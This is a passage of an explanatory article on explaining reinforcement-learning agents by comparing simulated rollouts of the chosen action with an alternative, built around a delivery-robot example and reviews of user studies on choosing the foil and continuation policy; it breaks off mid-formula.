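# Explaining an agent's action by comparing simulated consequences: choosing the alternative, the horizon and the level of detail

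## What a comparison of simulated consequences is and how one is made

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, a controller that steers a car through traffic, or a robot that carries parcels. Many agents learn their behaviour through training, and people who watch them often cannot tell why an agent took one action when another looked just as sensible. One way to explain the choice is to simulate what follows the action the agent took and what follows an action it did not take, then show a viewer the two futures side by side. The approach goes back to *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2018).

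### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state, which is its current situation, such as where a robot stands and what it carries, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that designers set high for events they want and low for events they do not. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

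A good policy collects reward over a whole run, so the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of the rewards. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, which amounts to

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, nothing is discounted and the return is a plain total.

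The same action can have different results by chance, so agents work with averages. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Because the return includes what the policy does afterwards, a poor first move can still have a high Q-value if the policy recovers from it quickly. In many agents, a neural network takes in the state and outputs one Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

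A simulator is a program that computes the next state from a state and an action. A video game is its own simulator, and engineers can write one for a robot from the physics. If no simulator exists, a neural network can learn to predict the next state from recorded experience. This learned simulator is called a world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how such models move part of an agent's training from the real environment into internal simulation, and warns that success depends on whether the model captures what is relevant to the decision. An explanation that relies on a world model also depends on this, because an error in the model, such as the wrong friction for a wet floor, carries over into the futures it generates.

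A rollout is a simulated run of states and actions from a given starting state, made by feeding each new state back into the simulator with the next action.

### A delivery robot at a junction

Suppose a robot with a parcel stands at a junction in a building. Its reward is +20 for delivery, −1 for every step and −60 for damage, which ends the run. There is no discounting. The robot has four options.

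| Action at the junction | What follows | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Delivery in 10 steps, for certain | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Wait one step, then detour | Delivery in 11 steps, for certain | 20 − 11 = 9 |
| Ramp | Delivery in 4 steps with probability 0.9; a damaging slip at step 3 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−63) = 8.1, expected |
| Stairs | Damage at step 1 | −1 − 60 = −61 |

The robot takes the detour, which is the right choice on these numbers, though it beats the ramp by less than two points. The ramp's 8.1 is an average over trips that each return either 16 or −63. A viewer who doesn't know these numbers sees the robot walk past a short ramp and take a route more than twice as long, and asks why.

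### Fact and foil

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews work on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concludes that people mostly ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they leave the other event unsaid. "Why did it take the detour?", for example, leaves out what the agent could have done instead. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber also allow for plain questions with no hidden alternative, which people ask out of curiosity. Miller takes the terms for the two events from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who calls the one that occurred the fact and the one that did not the foil. For an agent, the fact is the action it took, and the foil is the alternative action, or course of action, with which someone compares it.

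What counts as an explanation depends on the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came that year and not in other years, but it cannot explain why India had a famine when other countries in the same drought did not. That explanation has to cite the government's failure to store food. Likewise, a runner's steroids explain why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat a rival who also took them. Lipton proposes that an explanation of a contrast cites a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil, and leaves out everything they share.

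Likewise, at the junction, "The detour is safe" is a good reply to someone who expected the robot to take the ramp, but it doesn't answer someone who wondered why the robot didn't wait a moment first, since waiting is just as safe and adds only one step.

Miller also repeats Lipton's condition for a sensible contrast, that fact and foil should have "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out". Two rollouts from one state meet this condition about as fully as possible, because their histories are identical up to the moment of choice. But Miller objects to systems that answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations when the person wanted only the difference between them. Showing two videos side by side without marking the differences that matter comes close to this.

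### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers in this field use "counterfactual" to mean two quite different things, and the literature is hard to follow until you can tell them apart.

A comparison of simulated consequences is a kind of explanation that keeps the state the same and changes the action. For example, the simulated robot stands at the same junction but takes the ramp, and the viewer watches what happens.

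The other kind changes the state until the agent itself acts differently. For example, it might show that the robot at the junction would choose the ramp if the ramp were dry. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the actual state and in which the agent's policy picks another action. In its example from the arcade game Space Invaders, the agent moves right in the real frame and would shoot in a slightly altered one. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce such frames by optimisation. They search an internal representation of the frame for a nearby point at which the agent would prefer the other action, then turn that point back into a picture.

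The changed-state meaning of "counterfactual" comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. For example, when a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know what to change in the application. Gajcin and Dusparic start from this definition and list methods that contrast outcomes, such as van der Waa's, under a separate heading. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers up to 2024, uses the terms "counterfactual states" and "counterfactual sequences", and found five works on the first and six on the second. Usage still varies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods as generating a similar state with a different action, while *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the word to alternative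 actions or policies that would have led to better outcomes.

Lipton's paper distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual, although he was not writing about machines. Some run forward, from cause to effect, such as "had the robot taken the ramp, it might have slipped." Others run backward, such as "had the robot taken the ramp, something earlier must have been different." He agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that the backward ones are far vaguer, since any number of earlier differences could have led to the changed result. This is presumably why methods for counterfactual states require a minimal change. A forward simulation needs no such rule, but it cannot show what would have had to be different earlier. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) makes this point about ordinary world models, which only predict what comes next. The paper adds a reverse world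 model, which predicts the earlier state from the later one, to show users the state in which the agent would have chosen the action they preferred. Someone who wants to know how to get the robot to use the ramp therefore needs a different kind of explanation from the one described here.

### The basic procedure

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, describe an algorithm, COViz (short for Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), that serves well as the basic recipe. They tried it with agents that drive a simulated car on a multi-lane highway. For one state, it works like this:

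1. Save the state of the simulator at the moment of choice, and note which action the agent's policy picks there. That action is the fact.
2. Choose a foil and force the agent to take it.
3. Give control back to the agent's policy, let the simulation run until it has produced k new states, and store them. In the pseudo-code the forced action counts as the first of the k steps.
4. Reload the saved state.
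5. Let the agent take its preferred action and carry on by its own policy.
6. Show both futures.

The result is two rollouts (or two sets of them) from the same state, called contrastive action rollouts. One starts with the agent's action (the fact) and the other with the alternative (the foil).

COViz does this at every state the agent passes through. After each reload, the agent takes one step with its preferred action, and the routine repeats from the resulting state. The fact's rollout is a stretch of the agent's ordinary run, so it needs no separate simulation. The algorithm pairs it with the stored foil rollout once the run has ended. The maker has to simulate k foil steps for each state visited, but only once and offline. In the finished video, a red rectangle represents the car that took the foil. It starts out around the agent's own green car and moves away as the two futures diverge.

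Step 4 is easy to overlook, but the comparison depends on it. If the second rollout began with slightly different traffic, a viewer could not tell whether the other cars or the agent's action had caused the difference. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) raises the same concern about learned simulators, where two rollouts can each look plausible but be invalid as a comparison because hidden background factors changed between them. In the robot example, the parcel's weight and the wetness of the floor must be the same in both rollouts.

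### What the agent computed

A rollout shows what would follow an action, which need not be what the agent computed when it chose. The driving agents in the COViz experiments were neural networks that output Q-values for five actions. They did not simulate the future; the rollouts came from the simulator. On the causal view that Lipton sets out in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), to explain an event is to give its cause. A slip that would have come three steps after the choice cannot have caused the choice, but a low Q-value for the ramp can have, and the robot's network may have acquired that value from slips during training. The estimate may also be wrong. A robot whose network puts the ramp at −20 will avoid it even if every simulated trip ends in delivery. Some agents do look ahead. According to *WhatIf* (2026), the systems DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 score imagined rollouts with learned critics,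 networks that estimate how good a future is. Even so, the rollouts an agent imagined can differ from those the explainer later simulates. Yau and colleagues (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, tried to capture the agent's own expectations. They learn a "belief map" of the states an agent expects to reach after an action, and subtract the map for the second-best action from the map for the best. Amitai and colleagues concede that COViz "does not explicitly answer the original 'why' question" and claim only that viewers can infer an agent's preferences from it. Without further evidence about how the agent works, it is safer to call a pair of rollouts a justification, the term Miller's review uses for an account of why a decision is good that may leave out how the system reached it.

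### Five choices the procedure leaves open

Someone has to make several choices before this method produces anything a viewer can watch. These come up roughly in this order, and each can change what the viewer believes about the robot, even though the robot still takes the detour.

1. **The foil.** The viewer at the junction probably has the ramp in mind. Next to the stairs, almost any decision would look wise.
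2. **What the agent does after the foil.** The policy followed in a rollout after its first, imposed action is the continuation policy. COViz uses the agent's own. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that takes users' questions in ordinary language, can also hold the alternative action for a stretch of time or swap in a different control strategy altogether.
3. **The horizon**, which is the number of steps for which a rollout is simulated or shown. After two steps the robot has neither slipped on the ramp nor delivered by either route.
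4. **How to show chance.** Each future that chance allows after the same action is a branch. The ramp has two, and a maker who runs the simulator once will get the delivery nine times out of ten, and with it a video in which the robot seems to have made a mistake.
5. **Raw states or an outcome summary.** An outcome summary describes a rollout by events, concepts or totals in place of its states. For the detour, that could be a ten-step video of a robot in a corridor or the words "delivered at step 10, return 10".

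## Choosing the alternative action to show

The robot passed up three actions at the junction, so the maker has three possible foils. The maker can choose one in at least five ways: take the agent's second-best action, take its worst, let the viewer name an action, predict which action the viewer has in mind, or draw one at random. If the viewer is thinking of the ramp, these methods lead to the following comparisons.

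| Way of picking the foil | Foil | What the viewer sees next to the detour | Detour's lead in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best action | Wait | The same trip, one step later | 1 |
| Worst action | Stairs | Damage at step 1 | 71 |
| The viewer's own words, or a correct prediction | Ramp | Delivery in 4 steps nine times out of ten, otherwise a slip at step 3 | 1.9 |
| Random draw | Wait, ramp or stairs | Any of the above | 24.6 on average |

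Of the four actions, only the ramp shows the trade-off at this junction between a much shorter trip and a one-in-ten chance of damage. It ranks third, so anyone who considers only the second-best and worst actions will never show it.

### The agent's second-best action

COViz shows the agent's second-best action as the alternative by default. Amitai and colleagues assume that this is the most relevant foil, because it is the agent's most likely alternative and often gives non-experts the most informative contrast. It is also easy to find, since it is the action with the second-highest Q-value, and the comparison shows what separated the agent's two highest-valued actions. But both of their user studies used only this foil, so we can't tell from the results whether another would have helped viewers more. Amitai and colleagues leave the worst action and a user-selected action for future work.

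Showing the second-best action can be informative. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* compares belief maps for the two best actions in a taxi task. In one state, the maps showed two different but equally good policies, so a viewer could see that the agent had no strong reason to prefer either. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

Showing the second-best action fails at the junction because the two best actions lead to almost the same future, so the viewer watches one robot trail another by a single step. That is a fair answer to "why didn't it wait?" but doesn't help someone who asked about the ramp. The problem should be worse for an agent that sets a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, since the next-best angle is usually almost identical to the best. An alternative that the agent immediately undoes also produces nearly identical videos,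 but in that case the cause is what the agent does next. One remedy is to go down the ranking until an alternative leads to a different kind of outcome. At the junction, that means skipping the wait, which also ends in certain delivery, and choosing the ramp.

A ranking by Q-value also carries over the agent's mistakes. In the earlier example, the robot's network values the ramp at −20, although the robot never slips there and the ramp is worth 16. The second-best action by Q-value is still to wait, so the explanation compares the chosen action's return of 10 with a return of 9. The robot appears to have chosen well, although the ramp would have earned it 6 more points. Ranking the actions by their simulated returns instead puts the ramp first and reveals the mistake. This requires at least one rollout per action, and many more where chance matters, which is easy with four actions but takes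 a lot of computation with thousands.

### Foils that flatter the agent

Showing the worst action is useful to someone who wants to know what danger the agent is avoiding. For example, a safety inspector may want to see what would happen to the robot on the stairs and check that the network assigns a low Q-value to going there. Like the second-best action, the worst action can be selected using only a ranking of the actions.

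Comparing the detour with the stairs barely explains why the robot took the detour. The detour beats the stairs by 71 points, but waiting would have beaten them by 70 and the ramp by 69.1. A viewer who sees only this comparison can't tell whether the robot chose well or slightly badly. Whoever designs the explanation can test any alternative for this problem by asking whether the comparison would have looked much the same if the agent had chosen a different action.

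A random foil requires neither a ranking nor a viewer, and it keeps the maker from hand-picking a convenient one. Averaged over many draws, it gives a rough idea of how much the choice of action matters in a given state. But it also makes the chosen action look too good wherever a few actions are disastrous. The detour's average lead of 24.6 points over a random foil comes almost entirely from the stairs, and without them the average lead is 1.45 points. A single draw also has only a one-in-three chance of picking the ramp, and that chance shrinks as the number of actions grows.

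### Asking the viewer

If the viewer names the foil (the alternative action), the comparison addresses the question they have. Miller adds that people who name a foil unintentionally show which part of the model they do not understand. Amitai and colleagues suggest that letting users choose the foil could also build trust and help with debugging.

Letting the viewer name the alternative only works if they know what the agent could have done and the system can turn their words into actions. "Why not the ramp?" is easy to translate, but "Why didn't it go round by the quiet side?" describes a whole course of action. For such questions, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* gives extra value to the actions in the user's question and combines it with the agent's learned values to produce a foil policy, which follows the user's course as well as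 it can.

People often just ask "why the detour?" without naming the alternative, or foil, they have in mind. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) points out that the contrastive methods it reviews assume either a single foil or a user who knows which one they want. Reading the question as "why the detour rather than not the detour?" doesn't help, because a proper answer would have to give every cause of the detour, an argument Miller repeats from Lipton. The simplest solution is to ask the viewer, "rather than what?" If that isn't possible, as with a recorded video for a large audience, the maker has to guess the foil.

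### Predicting what the viewer has in mind

People guess each other's foils all the time, and Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how they do it. They wrote 15 short stories, each ending in an event and a why-question. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room that also has air conditioning. About 50 people read the stories and chose what the questioner meant from three options. Three other groups of about the same size chose among the events that matched those options. One group chose what could happen next, before learning what did, another chose the event closest to what happened, and the last chose what could have happened instead.

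Answers to "what could have happened instead?" correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. The three measures overlap considerably, but the first remained the strongest predictor when the researchers put all three into one model. They suggest that the event itself changes what seems possible. Once we know that Sally got up to cool the room, for example, the air conditioning becomes the obvious thing she might have used.

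This suggests that a maker could easily collect foils by showing a few dozen people the robot turning into the detour and asking what it could have done instead. Asking them beforehand what the robot will do is a slightly different question and, on this evidence, a worse guide. However, the stories were about people in everyday situations, and viewers may not know a robot's options as well as they know the ways to cool a room.

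Letting a language model guess the foil is riskier. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same stories to four models. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two small models matched it in 6 and 5, about as often as random guessing would. A system that takes questions in ordinary language would do better to confirm the foil with the user before running simulations.

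An explanation's maker can also take the foil from a policy that the viewer already knows. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes an agent by where it departs from such a policy, such as the one the user would have followed without the agent. If a building's porters always use the ramp, then using the ramp is the foil. Any method of predicting the viewer's foil can fail when viewers differ, because a foil that fits the average viewer may fit few actual ones.

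### An experiment with predicted, random and user-entered foils

The best evidence on whether the choice of foil matters comes from decision support, where a program advises a person who makes the decision. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of taking the foil from the model's ranking, because the model's closest alternative may not be the one a person would consider. They trained a second model to predict what people choose and used its predictions as foils.

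Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62 and rather inactive, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program recommends pilates. With a one-sided explanation, the participant reads all the reasons for choosing pilates. With a contrastive explanation, the participant reads that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

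The researchers analysed data from 628 participants, randomly assigned to five groups. Everyone solved five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. One group received no help and another received one-sided explanations. The other three received contrastive explanations, with a predicted foil, a random foil, or the participant's own first answer as the foil. The program was a simulation that gave the right answer on 71.4% of the tasks, while people working alone got about 30% right. The researchers measured learning by the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for the first five.

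| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the program when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

Participants who saw predicted foils learned about a third of a standard deviation more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The two groups were similarly accurate during the assisted tasks (56% against 58%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage over random foils was less certain (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues think this is partly because their random foils were fairly sensible, since any exercise on the list does a person some good. They expect a random medical treatment to be a much poorer foil, and the stairs at our junction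 are more like the medical treatment than the exercises.

Participants' learning did not differ significantly between predicted foils and foils taken from their own answers, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer predicting the foil over asking for it when the viewer is available. Participants felt less competent and less free when the program criticised an answer they had already given. This effect may be smaller for someone who only asks about a robot, because they have made no decision for the system to correct.

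The last column of the table is relevant to flattering foils because, whenever the program was wrong, the researchers' procedure also picked a wrong foil, and a worse one. Participants compared two bad options, saw an explanation of why the program's was better, and followed the program's choice as often as people who had seen no alternative. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this is why showing a second option did not make people more careful, and they recommend testing foils that are better than the program's choice. Rollouts carry the same risk, since viewers may approve of a robot's mistake if the video shows a worse one beside it.

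Viewers may not notice a poor foil. Participants reported about the same sense of competence, freedom and connection to the program with random foils as with predicted ones, so a satisfaction survey would not have distinguished the two.

Other parts of the result apply less well to rollouts. The participants read text that named the difference between two options, while a viewer of two rollouts has to find it. They also learned about exercise rather than an agent's behavior. The study supports choosing a foil that people would plausibly pick, but it doesn't show that people would learn as much from watching two rollouts as the participants did from reading two sentences.

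### Foils that miss the viewer's expectation

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested contrastive explanations of an agent's own actions. Programmers give belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so the system can look up the reasons for an action instead of inferring them from a neural network.

The foil determines which of those reasons the explanation includes. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the user names no foil, the system keeps every reason relevant to at least one valid foil, meaning an action the agent could have taken instead. For rollouts,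 this would mean showing the robot's wait, ramp and stairs rollouts together, which is complete but leaves the viewer to find the one that matters.

For the user study, Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none.

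Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 on a five-point scale for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But when participants saw both kinds, they preferred the contrastive one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the other two. Winikoff thinks the choice of foil may explain this. In one scenario where participants preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at all would have wanted to hear that it was ready, but the filter had removed that reason. Winikoff therefore advises makers to ensure that the foil matches the user's expectation, for example by having the user state it. This explanation is plausible, but Winikoff proposed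 it after seeing the results, and the study did not test it by varying the foil.

In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read a full explanation. Contrastive explanations did not give significantly more confidence than no explanation in any scenario, and neither kind of explanation significantly raised trust. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations put people off. The agents in this study behaved correctly, so the lower confidence was not warranted. A maker should therefore not assume that adding a comparison will reassure people, and any test should include viewers who see no comparison.

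### When the viewer already knows where the foil leads

Singh and colleagues' *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* gives a reason not to simulate the viewer's foil at all. They reason that a user who names the action they wanted has also implied its result. Someone who asks why the robot didn't pick up the milk knows that doing so would have left the robot holding milk. In their words, "the explanation is not what the user already knows or can infer". The user needs to see what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose that action.

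Their reverse world model produces this picture. It learns from the same recorded experience as the agent's ordinary world model, but with the order of events reversed and the rewards left out. The user names an action, the ordinary model predicts the state that would follow it, and the reverse model works back from that state to an earlier one that fits the agent's experience of taking that action.

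To test the pictures, Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a small game world with made-up recipes. They then made the agent fail by removing an object it didn't need, or by moving, blocking or removing one it did. In each of these four scenarios, 70 participants watched a video of the failure with four snapshots from it, and identified what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases. A random answer had a 1-in-16 chance (about 6%) of being right. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent expected.

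The explanation group was right 65% of the time and the other group 27%. The gap was widest when the researchers had moved an essential object (86% versus 33%), followed by when they had removed one (84% versus 42%) or blocked one (62% versus 27%). Both groups did poorly when the researchers had removed an unneeded object (27% versus 3%). The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the other group.

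These are large effects, but they don't show that the pictures work better than rollouts, because no participant saw a forward simulation of the foil. The task also suited the method. The researchers deliberately trained brittle agents in a world that never changed during training, then asked participants what had changed, so a picture of the world the agent expected nearly gave them the answer. These results don't show whether such a picture would help someone understand a choice between two reasonable options, such as the detour and the ramp.

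The objection holds when the viewer can foresee the foil's result and wants to know how to get the agent to choose it. A porter at the junction who knows that the ramp is short and that robots sometimes slip on it would learn nothing new from a rollout. The porter needs to know what would change the robot's choice. If p is the chance of a slip, the ramp's expected return is 16 − 79p, which exceeds the detour's 10 once p falls below about 0.076. The robot would therefore take the ramp if someone dried it enough to bring the chance of a slip from 10% down to 7%.

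It fails when the viewer is wrong about where the foil leads. A visitor who thinks the ramp is just a shortcut has named the right foil but expects the wrong outcome, and a rollout that shows a slip corrects that belief. The maker can check for this mistake by asking the viewer, before the simulation starts, "What do you think would have happened on the ramp?"

### A rule for choosing and labelling the foil

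For a viewer who wants to know why the agent acted as it did, the evidence supports an order of preference:

1. Ask the viewer for the foil, and simulate what they name. If they already foresee the result, show the changed state instead.
2. If you can't ask, use the action that people most often mention after they have seen what the agent did.
3. If you have no such data, go down the agent's ranking to the first action that leads to a different kind of outcome.
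4. Keep the worst action and random draws for questions about danger or about how much the choice matters, and don't use either as the only foil.

However the maker of the video chooses the alternative, they should also simulate the agent's other possible actions where practical. If one of these leads to a better outcome than the action the agent took, the comparison should include it. Otherwise, the video will present a mistake as the right choice.

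The label should state how the maker picked the foil and where the agent ranks it, because viewers can't work this out from the video. In the exercise experiment, the screen presented even the random foils as what many people would choose. Without a label, someone who sees the ramp next to the detour may take it for the robot's second choice. The label "Ramp: the action you asked about. The robot ranks it third of four, 1.9 points below the detour" prevents this mistake. With the label "Stairs: the robot's lowest-ranked action", the viewer knows not to read too much into how much better the detour looks.

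## Deciding what happens after the alternative action

A viewer who asks "why not the ramp?" has named only the first step. The robot still has to get across, and the comparison depends on how it does that. Left to itself, the robot hurries across in 4 steps, which gives the ramp its expected return of 8.1. Suppose the viewer is a porter who would cross slowly, in 6 steps, with a 2% chance of a slip at step 3. The porter's crossing has an expected return of

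0.98 × (20 − 6) + 0.02 × (−3 − 60) = 12.46

| What follows the first step onto the ramp | Question the comparison answers | Expected return | Detour's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own hurried crossing | What would this robot have got from the ramp? | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| The porter's slow crossing | Would the porter's plan have been better? | 12.46 | −2.46 |

The foil is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the continuation policy, which determines how the robot acts after the alternative action. A porter who sees only the robot hurrying across the ramp will blame the ramp, although most of the danger comes from how the robot drives on it.

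It still makes sense to start with the agent's own policy, as COViz does, because the ramp's Q-value is based on the agent following that policy afterwards. Rollouts under that policy therefore show the outcomes that the Q-value summarizes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits such a value into the outcomes expected at each future step, for the agent's best action and for worse ones. This continuation is right if the porter wants to know why the robot rated the ramp below the detour, because the detour is the better choice for a robot that hurries.

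### Agents in unfamiliar states

An agent often performs worse after a foil than it ordinarily does, because it seldom takes the foil and so gets little practice in the states that follow.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how badly agents can do in unfamiliar states. They let one trained agent control a simulated robot, then handed control to another agent in the middle of a successful run. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot that is hard to balance, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests. When they took over from other PPO agents, they failed 81.6% of the time. The states were manageable, since the agents that had reached them rarely fell. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often couldn't recover from another agent's.

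The effect varies a lot between robots. On the four-legged Ant, the failure rate of PPO agents rose only from about 1% to 3.5%. A single forced action also leaves an agent much closer to its usual states than taking over from an unfamiliar agent does, so the Humanoid figure is probably too high for most foils.

The agent's own Q-values give some warning that it will fail from a given state. Lan and colleagues found that agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, had lower average Q-values in the states from which they went on to fail (103 against 305 on Humanoid, with a wide spread in both groups). But a low value can also mean that any policy would do badly from that state. The maker can check this by starting a different competent policy from the same state. If that policy succeeds where the agent fails, the failure comes from the agent's follow-up.

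### When the agent undoes the foil

Amitai and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their agents recovered too well from the alternative action. To pick a few moments to show participants, they tried states with a large gap in Q-value between the agent's actions, where the choice should matter. But in these states, the driving agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path after the one forced action, so the two videos were "almost identical". The researchers note that this depends on the domain, because in some environments an agent can't return to its original path.

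The same thing can happen at the junction. Suppose the robot can step back off the ramp. One step on, one step back and the ten-step detour make 12 steps, for a return of 8. With a 10% chance of a slip, carrying on across the ramp is worth 8.1, so the robot carries on. If that chance rises above about 10.1%, turning back is better. The ramp's Q-value is then 8, the detour's return minus two wasted steps. The video shows the robot stepping onto the ramp, stepping back and taking the detour, so a viewer learns nothing about crossing the ramp.

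For their main studies, Amitai and colleagues instead chose moments by comparing how highly the agent valued the last states of the two rollouts. This keeps moments where the futures end differently and drops those where the agent recovers. The resulting videos are more informative, but a viewer who sees only these moments may think that a single different action usually matters more than it does.

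This measure only changes which moments viewers see. To change what happens after the foil, Amitai and colleagues propose that future work should make the agent take a sequence of alternative actions. They expect this to matter most when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because the agent can easily correct a single slightly different angle at the next step.

### Holding the alternative for longer

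*TalkToAgent* does this for an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks by setting the voltages of two pumps every 20 seconds. In the paper's examples, the foil lasts for ten decisions, from second 4,000 to second 4,200, and then the agent takes over again.

The user can ask for a fixed setting, such as 2.5 volts on the first pump, or for a manner of acting, such as "more conservative". The system turns the word "conservative" into a number α between 0 and 1 and smooths the agent's recorded actions:

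new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

If the pump is at 2 volts and the agent jumps to 4, an α of 0.3 gives 2.6, then 3.02, then 3.31. The user can also request a different controller, such as one that only switches a pump between two settings. One language model writes the controller as code, and another checks that it does what the user asked.

In one example, the agent's actions made the level in one tank move away from its target before moving towards it. The user asked what the opposite behaviour would have done. In the simulation, it reduced the problem in that tank but worsened a similar problem in another tank, and overall control was poorer. Simulating only a single 20-second change would have been much less likely to reveal this.

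The smoothed actions come from a recording of the original run, so unlike the replacement controller, they don't respond to what happens in the new run. If a tank began to overflow, a cautious operator would react, but the smoothed actions would continue unchanged. For the same reason, it is better to simulate the porter's slow crossing with a rule ("on the ramp, move at low speed") than with a fixed list of six movements.

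Forcing more actions also takes the agent further from the states it was trained on. When the agent regains control, it may face something like the takeovers that Lan and colleagues tested. Anyone who makes a video with a forced sequence should therefore mark when the agent regains control, so that viewers don't attribute what comes later to the alternative they asked about.

How long the alternative needs to last depends on how quickly its effects fade. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* points out that changing a spacecraft's throttle alters its speed at once but soon stops mattering, while a dose of insulin takes time to work and then acts for a long time. The agent can't take back a dose, so changing a single one may be enough to make the two simulated futures differ.

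### Searching for a better sequence

The same paper lets an algorithm find the alternative sequence. Given a recorded run τ, it looks for another run τ′ from the same starting state that earns a higher return with the smallest change in actions. It measures the change as

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the recorded and alternative actions at step i, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm trains a new policy to maximise the return minus λD, so a larger λ keeps the alternative closer to what the agent did. A user can also require a fixed rule in certain states, such as a doctor's instruction for low blood glucose.

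The main example is an hour of simulated insulin treatment, with a decision every three minutes. The recorded doses had a return of 12.8. The algorithm found a sequence of doses that followed a rule to give 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL, and that had a return of 13.7 and a D of 1.13.

This method finds a small change that would have done better, which is useful to an engineer or a clinician. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) presents it as a way to diagnose and refine an agent's behaviour. The method does not explain why the agent didn't follow the viewer's own plan, because the algorithm doesn't take that plan as input and discards any alternative that does worse. Someone who watches only the results will therefore see only cases where the agent could have done better.

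Some of the improvement may also be luck, because a test case counted as a success if at least one of several attempts beat the recording. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the method found a better run for 81% of the test cases in a single environment. Rerunning the agent's original policy, with no search, did so for 61%. The paper includes no user study to test whether these sequences help people understand an agent.

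### Building a policy from the viewer's question

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* starts from what the viewer asked. Its example is an agent that crosses a grid, and a viewer who asks why it moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. Van der Waa and colleagues turn this question into a foil policy by adding two sets of values:

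Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's learned values. Q_I holds a bonus for the actions named in the question, here "right" in general and "up" next to a wall. The agent then chooses from Q_f as it normally would from Q_t. The bonus must be large enough to raise the named action's value above that of the agent's preferred action. At the junction, the detour's value is 1.9 higher than the ramp's, so the ramp needs a bonus of more than 1.9.

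The method learns Q_I by simulating n steps from the state in question, sₜ, and rewarding the named action a_f in each simulated state sᵢ:

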